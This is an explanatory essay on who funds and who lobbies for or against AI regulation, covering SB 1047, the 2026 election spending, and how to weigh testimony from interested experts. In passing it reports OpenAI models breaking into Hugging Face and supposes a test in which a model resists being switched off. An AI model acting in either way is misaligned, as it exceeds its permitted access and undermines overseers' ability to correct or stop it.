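No single network funds everyone who wants AI regulation. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, distinguishes the safety camp from a populist camp. The safety camp includes Anthropic, which gave $40 million to a political nonprofit, while the populist camp draws on tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors.

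### Fellows paid by donors

The best-known complaint about this network came from Politico, which reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that started in 2022 with Open Philanthropy's money, recruited and placed them. Fellows had worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and with congressional committees that handle technology.

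Critics told Politico that the network was steering Congress towards distant dangers and away from problems such as biased algorithms. They also suspected that it favoured rules, such as licences for the most powerful models, that OpenAI and Anthropic could afford but smaller rivals could not. Sacks, by contrast, complains that donors are stirring up public distrust of AI, which would mean the money pays for attacks on the leading AI companies rather than protecting them. The same donor could do some of each, but a critic who makes both accusations should explain which grants served which purpose.

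Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon, not its donor, chose the fellows. Outside groups often pay for fellows in Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, for example, has placed scientists there since 1973. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were supporting a group of the association's AI fellows in the Senate. An objection to Horizon's fellows based on who pays them would also apply to these fellows.

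A fellow who drafts a question for a senator has influence, but the senator decides whether to ask it. The donor's strongest influence probably comes earlier, when it decides which subjects to fund fellows in. If it pays for twelve fellows who know about loss of control of AI, and nobody pays for fellows who know about automated decisions in welfare offices, officials will hear more about loss of control even if every fellow is fair. Measuring this effect would require comparing the hearings and bills of offices that had such fellows with those of similar offices that did not, and no such comparison seems to exist.

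### What the donor's defenders can show

The simplest reply to concerns about the field's reliance on a single donor is that nobody else was paying. Companies have weak commercial reasons to fund research that might delay their products, as Berger and Oehlsen point out, and in 2015 governments were hardly involved. A field with one early funder isn't necessarily a front for that funder. But the lack of other funders explains the reliance without showing that it is harmless.

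The second reply is that grantees disagree with their funder and with each other. Berger and Oehlsen cite studies of biological weapons by two groups that had received money from Open Philanthropy. One group found that language models could help people with little laboratory training to develop new pathogens. The other, the research organisation RAND, found that the models of the time did not substantially raise the risk of a biological attack. Open Philanthropy also ran an essay contest for arguments that might change its mind about AI, and gave the top prize to a Forecasting Research Institute paper that strongly challenged its views.

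Open Philanthropy helped fund the work behind two very different estimates of the risk from AI: the 5 percent reported by AI Impacts and the 0.12 percent given by the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration. A donor that only wanted alarming numbers would probably not have funded the second.

This is good evidence that the donor does not dictate results. It is weaker evidence that the donor chooses people and topics neutrally, because most of the disagreements are between people who consider the danger worth studying and differ over how large it is. A staff member who works on its AI grants has written that, in their personal judgement, superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone, though they are less sure after allowing for other people's opinions. Someone with that view can fund a sceptical forecaster in good faith but is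 less likely to fund a team that thinks the whole subject is a distraction.

### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

Some of the most detailed criticism of these donors comes from people who share their fears. The Center for AI Policy wanted a strict law requiring developers of powerful models to get a licence and independent audits. It closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. Open Philanthropy and other donors had decided not to fund it.

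The Center's former staff put only part of the blame on donors. One of them wrote that the group hired too quickly, put people in the wrong jobs and never agreed on a clear direction, and that two members of the founding team left early. This person first assumed that donors opposed advocacy in general, but concluded after talking to people who knew the field that donors were willing to fund it and set a very high standard. Donors mainly worried that a clumsy campaign could turn AI safety into a partisan issue and use up officials' limited time. The former employee also estimated that less than 3 percent of AI safety funding goes to advocacy.

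The executive director thought the field employed about three researchers for each advocate because grant-makers more often had backgrounds in research than in political advocacy, and because people tend to understand and trust work like their own. He examined the public profiles of staff at five large AI safety funders and counted one person with definite expertise in political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with a little experience. He counted each borderline case as half an expert and each of the ten as 0.15 of one, for a total of 5. By a similar method he counted 19 people with research backgrounds, nearly four for every political expert.

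He chose the weights himself and relied largely on LinkedIn profiles. He had also just lost his organisation for lack of grants. Different weights would change the ratio, which would have been 15 to 1 if he had counted only the people who clearly belonged to one group or the other. But almost any reasonable choice leaves researchers well ahead. The link between donors' backgrounds and their decisions is less certain, because a donor might prefer research for the reasons the former employee gave. Open Philanthropy had warned in 2016 that its methods could leave decisions to an "intellectually insulated" group of people who reinforced each other's opinions.

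The closure is some evidence against the theory that donors are manufacturing a public panic. The donors let a group fail that was openly asking Congress for strong laws against catastrophic risk, and they spent far more on research. The closure also supports the critics' complaint that too few people control the money, since a handful of grant-makers could decide whether the group's arguments reached Congress.

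### Shared habits of thought

Safety advocates often encounter the same ideas through the same channels. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) traces the field's origins to effective altruism, the philosophy of existential risk and early work on AI safety. It examines four ways in which the field's ideas spread: careers advice and online forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Princeton CITP, the university centre where Shazeda Ahmed presented the work in progress, noted that members of this community are spread across companies, universities and policy organisations, and keep contributing to public debate about AI from these different positions.

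An official might therefore hear the same argument from a company researcher, a think tank and a fellow, and count one source as three. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on Ahmed's study to propose rules for the field. Its summary of the findings mentions close networks, shared jargon, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a fairly small group's influence on policy. It recommends that researchers publish their materials and let outsiders check them.

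Under a standard formula, the average of *n* people's estimates is about as reliable as the average from *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people, where *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Fifty advocates with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about three independent people, and with a correlation of 0.1 to between eight and nine. Nobody has measured *r* for safety advocates, so these numbers are only illustrations, but they show that even a small correlation makes a large group much less informative than the same number of independent experts. The formula applies equally to engineers who trained in the same laboratories, and to investors who read the same newsletters and own shares in the same companies.

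Outsiders have also complained that the field is closed to people who think differently. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) cites scholars who blamed the field's ties to effective altruism and related movements for ideological uniformity, and others who thought its focus on technology led it to neglect social effects. It adds that the field has since broadened to include work on governance and on the safety of whole systems rather than single models. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped some of academia's faults by building their own institutions, but may have lost some of its strengths. One such strength is peer review by strangers. Criticism on an online forum can be quicker and harsher than a journal's, but most of the forum's readers already accept that the subject is important.

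Shared habits, such as using the same jargon and trusting the same people, are a reason to give less weight to agreement among advocates, but they aren't evidence that the shared opinion is false. Most fields have such habits, and some of those fields are usually right.

### Employees who can lose their jobs

Safety staff inside AI companies see unreleased models and details of accidents that few outsiders see. They also depend on the company for their salary, shares and access, and can lose all three if they say too much. Sceptics, however, suspect them of exaggerating the danger to make their employer's products look powerful.

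OpenAI has had such disputes for several years. In 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had worked on safety, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned the same year, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks of human-level AI, and that the communications and lobbying teams had a growing say over what they could publish. He also exposed exit agreements under which departing staff risked losing their shares. *OpenAI #15*, a commentary by a fierce critic of the company, credits OpenAI with correcting those terms quickly once they became public.

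People also leave by choice. In February 2026 at least four senior figures left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week, some with public warnings. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reported that one of them, the Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, wrote in a two-page public letter that "the world is in peril". Their reasons varied, and we can learn little from these resignations about colleagues who stayed and were content.

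The most serious case so far began on 1 October 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

OpenAI said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also alleged a pattern of misconduct with several violations, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), but it gave no details and did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face.

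The researchers give a separate account of each case. Korbak said OpenAI told him, in conversation but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak and colleagues say she had permission to use the account for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove her access, but it did not. They say she reported a sensitive message within minutes of opening it by accident. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to inspection. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and believed that senior managers supported him. All three deny leaking to The Information, a news site that had published an article about OpenAI's Astra model.

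The two accounts overlap more than the public argument suggests. Wang agrees that she opened the email, and the researchers concede that OpenAI was still working out its policies for the Hugging Face investigation during the investigation itself. A manager could sincerely believe that Korbak had broken a rule that Korbak sincerely believed did not exist. OpenAI could clear up much of this by publishing the rules that applied in August and what it thinks each person did, with the secrets removed. Until then, its claim that the policies were "clear" has little public support. Balesni's claim that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests also goes further than the evidence, because it is an inference about motive.

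Korbak and colleagues, who are hardly neutral witnesses, report that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. The fear would be understandable even if OpenAI had good grounds for each dismissal, because staff who don't know what the three dismissed employees did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing the same. Employees with worries will probably say less in public and to outside auditors.

Auditors depend on AI companies for access, so even an evaluator that takes no money from a company could lose something by angering it. METR could examine the incident only because OpenAI invited it. Sam Altman promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators continuing access like that of employees, but the three researchers fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal as a reason to limit that access.

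### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

Companies can also put pressure on critics they don't employ. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas for documents to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised its plan to become a for-profit business, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). They included the San Francisco Foundation, a charity that had objected because of its interest in philanthropy rather than a fear of extinction.

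The case that attracted the most attention involved Encode, a three-person nonprofit that had helped draft SB 53, a California law on AI transparency (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a demand for his messages about the bill to legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, which he called intimidation. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, another small critic, received a similar demand that covered his contacts with journalists and legislators.

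OpenAI said it issued the subpoenas because of its lawsuit with Elon Musk. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that Encode had taken Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to find out whether a competitor was behind its critics, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He described delivery by a sheriff as standard and denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the groups kept dodging questions about "who is really funding them", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode and had nothing to do with the bill. Johnston said he would happily have answered "man I wish" if asked about Musk's money.

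It is fair to ask who funds an advocacy group, and Musk owned a competing AI company, but answering that question does not require years of correspondence with legislators about a state law. *OpenAI #15* reports that the judge admonished OpenAI for how far its requests went. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that the tactic "doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk, although he agreed that Musk was "out to get us".

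A jury threw out Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Bennett, 2026, *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Encode helped organise *Pacing the Frontier* two months later, so the subpoenas did not silence it. A group with three employees, none of them a lawyer, might have found it harder to carry on.

The entries below are rough judgements about a typical member of each group, and many individuals will not fit them.

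| Kind of advocate | Technical knowledge | Policy knowledge | Dependence on a funder | Dependence on a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize-winning scientists | Very high | Low to moderate | Low for their own income, higher for their institutes | Low, unless they still work for one |
| Safety researchers in companies | High | Low to moderate | Low | High: salary, shares and access |
| Safety researchers in nonprofits | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | High | Moderate: access to models and staff |
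| Policy researchers | Moderate | High | High at think tanks, lower for tenured academics | Usually low |
| Campaign staff | Low to moderate | High on how laws pass, less on how they work | High | Usually low, but some groups take company money |
| Fellows in government offices | Varies widely | Moderate, and grows on the job | High during the fellowship | Low, unless companies fund the programme |

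## What AI companies say and spend against regulation

People who lobby against AI rules often have a financial stake as clear as any safety advocate's, but their arguments may still be right. California's Senate Bill 1047 of 2024 is a good test case because many of the best-known companies, investors and scientists in the dispute took a public position on it.

### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and three campaign groups sponsored it, including Encode Justice (now Encode) and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million worth of computing to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), which examined an earlier draft in June, estimated that 10²⁶ operations was about ten times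 as much computing as any existing model had used.

Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The bill banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, but it did not require developers to get the state's permission to train or release a model.

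Developers also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and leave staff free to warn the authorities. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to the public, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model just above the threshold, the maximum penalty for a first violation was about $10 million.

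### Experts on both sides

ThePrint reported that OpenAI opposed the bill and that Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern. Fortune (2024) listed the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator among the critics, along with the scientists Yann LeCun, then at Meta; Andrew Ng, who once led Google's AI research team; and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for deep learning with LeCun, supported the bill, as did Stuart Russell.

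Both sides promoted their scientists' credentials. Senator Wiener's office announced that the two most cited AI researchers of all time supported the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and described Li as California's top AI academic. These credentials don't show that the scientists judged the bill correctly, because liability, audits and the economics of start-ups are outside the main expertise of all six.

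The scientists' connections also received uneven attention. Lovely pointed out in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that Fortune published Li's article against the bill without mentioning her billion-dollar start-up, which Andreessen Horowitz had backed, and that the politicians who cited the article didn't mention it either. Fortune did disclose that Wiener's office had helped to arrange Bengio's reply. Pelosi may also have had a political interest, since Wiener wanted her seat in Congress and her daughter might compete with him for it, according to Fortune.

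### The arguments against the bill

Ng argued that the evidence was too thin. He accused supporters of "irresponsible fear-mongering about AI's hypothetical harms" and wanted governments to fund research first, then restrict harmful uses. House Science Committee Democrats cited a statistical paper that disputed whether language models suddenly acquire new abilities. This was a serious argument in 2024, because no AI system had caused anything close to a critical harm, and a law written for an imagined danger may fail to address the real one.

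Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) replied in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that companies should not mind being accountable for risks they consider science fiction. That is unconvincing, because the companies would have had to pay for audits and paperwork even if the risks never materialised. A better reply is that the bill would have produced some of the missing evidence by requiring developers to test their models and record the results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

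The case for the bill also did not depend on a high probability of extinction. The median superforecaster on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel thought an AI disaster much smaller than extinction was more likely than not by 2050. The argument that the evidence is thin has weakened further since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a break-in that might have been reportable under the bill.

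A second objection was that the bill would hurt small firms and open models, which anyone can download and modify. Li (2024) warned in *California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem* that developers would hesitate to build on a model if a "kill switch" could delete it, and that students would lose access to the models they study. LeCun predicted that without open models, AI start-ups "will just die" (The Nation, 2024). The AI Alliance added in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that open models let outsiders find and fix security flaws.

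Marcus replied to Li that the shutdown duty did not apply to open models once they had left the original developer's control, which is true of the final text. The $100 million threshold also exempted nearly all small firms and universities. But many of them build on models that large companies give away, so a law that discouraged those companies from sharing could hurt firms it didn't regulate.

The bill did give large companies a reason to hesitate. If someone else modified an open model with less than $10 million of extra training, the original developer kept some responsibility for the result. The Assembly committee supported the bill, but in June, when examining a similar rule, it doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety after that much modification. The final text required reasonable care instead of a guarantee, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

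In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) accepted that complying with the bill would be hard for open models much more advanced than those of the time. He argued that this was justified because nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release. The critics were therefore right that the bill might reduce the supply of open models, and the remaining disagreement was whether the added safety was worth it.

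Critics also told Fortune that the bill could concentrate power over AI in a few rich companies. Compliance has fixed costs, which large companies can bear more easily than smaller competitors. However, a smaller competitor would have been exempt until it spent $100 million on computing for a single model, and by then it could probably afford an auditor. Several of the large companies that would supposedly have benefited opposed the bill, but this is only weak evidence against the objection, because a company may oppose a rule that costs it money even if the rule hurts its rivals more.

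OpenAI (2024), among others, made the argument about China. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that a single set of federal rules would help the United States stay ahead, and that SB 1047 could drive engineers out of California. If the race is close, even a few months' delay could matter, and Chinese laboratories that sell nothing in California would not have to obey the state's laws.

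Bengio and colleagues replied that SB 1047 was less restrictive than the rules in China and Europe. The bill also applied to any developer doing business in California, so a company could not have avoided it by moving its head office elsewhere. OpenAI said its voluntary federal commitments reinforced what it already did, which suggests that similar duties would not have slowed it much. The China argument is much stronger against a pause or a licensing system than against SB 1047.

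Finally, opponents said that existing law and federal programmes were enough. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) said the requirements were premature and duplicated federal work. The California Chamber of Commerce wanted liability to rest with the user who intended harm. People could already sue a careless developer, but only after the damage was done, and no company can pay for a disaster that costs more than everything it owns.

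The federal programmes were also easy to undo. OpenAI's letter relied heavily on voluntary commitments and an executive order by President Biden, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Anthropic (2024) agreed that national security risks might be best handled by the federal government but doubted that Congress would act in time.

Wiener said that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is slightly unfair, since OpenAI objected in the letter to state officials overseeing protections against chemical and biological weapons. But it suggested no change to the protections themselves.

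Other industry criticism was more specific and improved the bill. An early draft exempted models without dangerous abilities but required developers to certify that a model qualified before training it, when there was nothing to test. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "catch-22", and the Assembly committee proposed removing the exemption. Some other claims were false, at least about the final bill. For example, critics had warned that founders could go to jail for innocent paperwork mistakes, but the version that passed relied on civil penalties.

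### Why the governor vetoed it

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a model's size and cost are poor guides to its danger. He said smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards even to the basic functions of large systems.

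Newsom rejected two of the opponents' main arguments, that there was no problem to solve and that California should leave regulation to the federal government. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Opponents of regulation therefore can't cite the veto as a finding that AI poses no serious risk. His point about small models supports a law that covers more developers, which is the opposite of what Li and the investors wanted. But he shared the critics' demand for rules based on empirical evidence.

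The message doesn't show how much the companies' lobbying influenced him. Eight members of Congress from his own party had also asked for a veto.

### The laws that passed later

Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. It does not require them to be able to shut a model down. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 draft would only have required them to disclose whether they could.

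New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, brings back another part of SB 1047. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028.

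Anthropic's position changed as the bills did. In its first letter on SB 1047, it did not support the bill as written. The legislature then dropped a proposed regulator and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred. Anthropic had criticised both provisions. In August 2024 it told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, though it was not certain. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 (Anthropic, 2025).

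OpenAI opposed SB 1047 outright. Kwon later denied that the company had opposed SB 53. By 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was among the main donors to a campaign for a federal law that would override state AI laws.

### The 2026 elections

That campaign is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million and wants light regulation under a single national law. Gage lists $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from Brockman and his wife, Anna.

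A rival network, Public First, started a few months later and wants stricter rules. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First's super PACs. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that Anthropic did not allow the company's gift to be used on elections. But a gift that covers a group's other costs can free up other donors' money for elections.

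The two networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic congressional primary in June 2026. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined figure of $21.3 million. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

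Leading the Future therefore kept Bores out of Congress but did not get an opponent of regulation in his place. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin of Encode said Bores was polling in single digits before the network got involved. Calvin suggests that the attacks helped Bores, but Public First's millions could also explain his rise.

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. It spent the most, $4.8 million, on supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost. The House candidates it backed in close races in Montana and North Carolina also lost. In one Florida district, Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat it backed, beat a Republican whom Public First supported.

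Most of Public First's other Republicans lost too, but its Democrats won. One of them was Wiener, who will represent Pelosi's San Francisco district.

Gage also reports that all 11 targets of two populist groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, lost. That total counts Jon Husted in Ohio twice, because both groups targeted him. Nine of the ten people targeted were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

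Party loyalty could explain most of these results. In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but this doesn't show how many were thinking about safety laws. Many voters object to data centres because of noise, water use or electricity bills, and voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

### What the published totals count

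Published totals for this political money range from about $50 million to $250 million. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the highest total, which includes money from the cryptocurrency industry. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts donations instead of spending, and criticises rich donors on both sides for drowning out ordinary voters.

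| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Spending by Leading the Future and Public First in primaries only | Sledge |
| $72.3 million | Election spending by AI-focused super PACs, recorded by 6 November | Gage |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 seats in Congress | Stan |
| Over $180 million | Donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits, as of September | Campaign Legal Center |
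| $250 million | Spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together | White |

Cryptocurrency groups spent about $170 million of White's total, which leaves about $80 million for AI. That matches the $79 million from White's own tracker. Gage relies on a different tracker with a somewhat lower total. The two trackers may count different groups, and some spending may be missing from official records. In the South Carolina race, for example, Gage found $3.2 million in official records but $4.8 million in press reports.

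The $180 million is much higher because it measures donations rather than election spending. Leading the Future ended the campaign with over $20 million unspent, and Anthropic's $40 million was not for elections. If the Campaign Legal Center counted all of Anthropic's gift, the two sums account for about $60 million of the roughly $100 million gap. The rest could have gone to staff, lobbying or other advertising.

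Some of the money is also hard to trace. Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

Gage's figures are the most useful for comparing the two sides. Groups that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million, and groups that favour stricter rules spent $44.4 million. The second figure includes the populist groups as well as Public First. The side that favoured stricter rules spent more and had an AI company among its largest backers, so the 2026 campaign was not a contest between industry money and unfunded advocates.

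### Companies divided against each other and their staff

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement in 2023. A year later, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, Google expressed concern and Anthropic gave it guarded support. Someone can fear extinction from AI and still oppose a particular bill, and OpenAI said in its letter that it supported the aim of developing AI safely. But companies whose leaders signed the statement can't easily argue, as Ng does, that the harms are hypothetical.

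Anthropic may support rules partly because it already follows them and they would burden its competitors. But it told Newsom that Google and OpenAI had adopted similar safety policies, and the bill's extra costs would have fallen most heavily on large developers without such policies.

Employees also disagreed with their companies. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that in September 2024, staff at leading AI companies signed a letter supporting SB 1047. They wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", and that companies could feasibly test for these risks. The signers included Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI before he left, and the head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI.

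Two other former OpenAI employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), accused the company of choosing to "fearmonger and offer excuses". They preferred Anthropic's approach of requesting specific changes, though they disliked some of its requests.

The same split appeared in the 2026 elections. OpenAI staff helped fund Dream NYC, a group allied with Public First, while the company's president funded Leading the Future. In October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

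## How to weigh warnings and opposition from interested parties

An official who ignored everyone with a stake in AI rules would have few knowledgeable people left to ask. Most officials also can't judge the technical arguments themselves. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five things a layperson can check when two experts disagree: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, what third parties think of their competence, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

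### Goldman's five tests

Laypeople often can't tell whether a technical claim is true, but they can notice when one expert keeps answering the other's points and the other doesn't respond. Goldman treats this as a modest sign of expertise, and warns that well-coached speakers can seem better informed than they are. On SB 1047, Bengio conceded that the bill would be hard on very advanced open models and explained why he accepted that drawback, while OpenAI hardly addressed the bill's provisions in its letter. Advocates do worse by this test on the proposed ban on superintelligence, because their statement doesn't address Dean Ball's questions about who would define and inspect the banned systems.

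Agreement among experts doesn't help much in deciding which camp to trust, since each has a letter with over a thousand signatures. Credentials, which Goldman counts as appraisals by third parties, don't help much either, since Hinton and LeCun are in opposite camps but shared the Turing Award for the same work. Both camps also have interests at stake, though of different kinds and sizes.

Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence. Only someone with astronomical training can predict an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to check the prediction. AI experts and company leaders have predicted AI's abilities better than superforecasters have. But in the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-range accuracy was not linked to their estimates of the risk from AI. Companies' warnings about regulation are easier to check. Opponents of SB 1047 predicted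 that it would drive engineers out of California and deprive start-ups of open models. The bill was vetoed, so those predictions were not tested, but the New York and Illinois laws that take effect in January 2027 will allow a partial test.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is sceptical that laypeople can reliably improve their opinions by judging the experts instead of the issue. That scepticism seems justified for extinction risk. An official can use the tests to expose a fraud or a weak argument, but not to determine whether Hinton or LeCun is right.

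### How much an interested opinion is worth

Some arithmetic makes the test of interests more useful. A statement is evidence for a claim only if the speaker is more likely to make it when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. Multiplying the claim's prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. If the ratio is 1, the statement should not change anyone's mind.

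The percentages in the next few examples are made up. Suppose a company would oppose 95 percent of the rules that are bad for the public and 80 percent of the good ones. Its opposition to a rule has a likelihood ratio of 95/80, or about 1.2. An official who thought the rule equally likely to be good or bad should now put the chance that it is bad at 54 percent.

Now suppose an advocate would warn of a danger 95 percent of the time if it were real and 70 percent of the time if it were not. A warning is then about 1.4 times as likely if the danger is real, which would raise an official's estimate of the danger's probability from 50 percent to 58, or from 5 percent to only 6.7.

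These examples don't show that advocates deserve more trust than companies. If the advocate would warn of a danger that isn't real 90 percent of the time, the ratio falls below 1.1. Nobody has measured these percentages for either side, and measuring them would require knowing which rules were good and which dangers were real. The arithmetic does show that even sincere testimony is weak evidence when it is predictable.

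Unexpected testimony is much stronger evidence. The same company would fail to oppose 20 percent of good rules but only 5 percent of bad ones, so its acceptance is four times as likely if a rule is good. That would raise an official's confidence in the rule from 50 percent to 80 percent. The advocate would decline to warn 30 percent of the time if the danger were unreal and 5 percent if it were real, so the absence of a warning is six times as likely if the danger is unreal. Reassuring results from groups funded by worried donors, such as RAND's study of biological attacks, therefore deserve extra weight.

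A company's support for a rule is weaker evidence if the rule would also hurt its rivals. If the company would support 60 percent of good rules like this and 50 percent of bad ones, the ratio drops from 4 to 1.2. The ratio for Anthropic's guarded support for SB 1047 is probably between those two figures, because the bill would have cost some of its rivals more.

Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of economic studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may mostly pay for studies of drugs they expect to do well. Either way, when a drug company pays for a study, a reader learns more from an unfavourable conclusion than from a favourable one.

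### Why an interest does not refute an argument

These ratios apply only to claims a listener has to take on trust. If the listener can check each step of an argument, the speaker's motives no longer matter. Fei-Fei Li had a start-up when she warned that SB 1047 could discourage companies from sharing open models, but anyone could read in the bill that the original developer kept some responsibility after a cheap modification. Likewise, if Anthropic publishes a test in which a model resists being switched off, and outsiders can repeat it, the company's interest in making its products seem powerful doesn't change the result.

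The speaker's interest still matters for claims that outsiders can't check, such as the results of secret tests or a prediction about which firms would leave a state. It also affects which arguments the public hears. A company can make only sound points against a bill and still leave out a strong point in the bill's favour, and a campaign group that supports the bill can leave out a strong point against it. Readers won't find these omissions by checking the points each side makes, but they might by listening to its opponents.

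People who reject an argument because of who is paying for it can miss a useful point. The California Chamber of Commerce had an obvious interest in weakening SB 1047, but it was right that developers could not certify a model as safe before training it.

### Why a thousand names may count as five

Goldman illustrates the problem with counting experts by imagining a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing one follower or a thousand, even if the guru is usually right.

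Even a researcher who sometimes disagrees with Hinton may add no evidence by agreeing with him. Suppose a researcher agrees with Hinton 80 percent of the time when he is right and 80 percent of the time when he is wrong. The ratio of these rates is 1, so the researcher's agreement adds nothing to Hinton's opinion. If the researcher would agree only 40 percent of the time when Hinton is wrong, the ratio is 2 and the agreement is further evidence that he is right. A researcher who agrees after working through Hinton's reasons and looking for objections is more like the second case, while one who agrees because Hinton won a Turing Award is more like the first.

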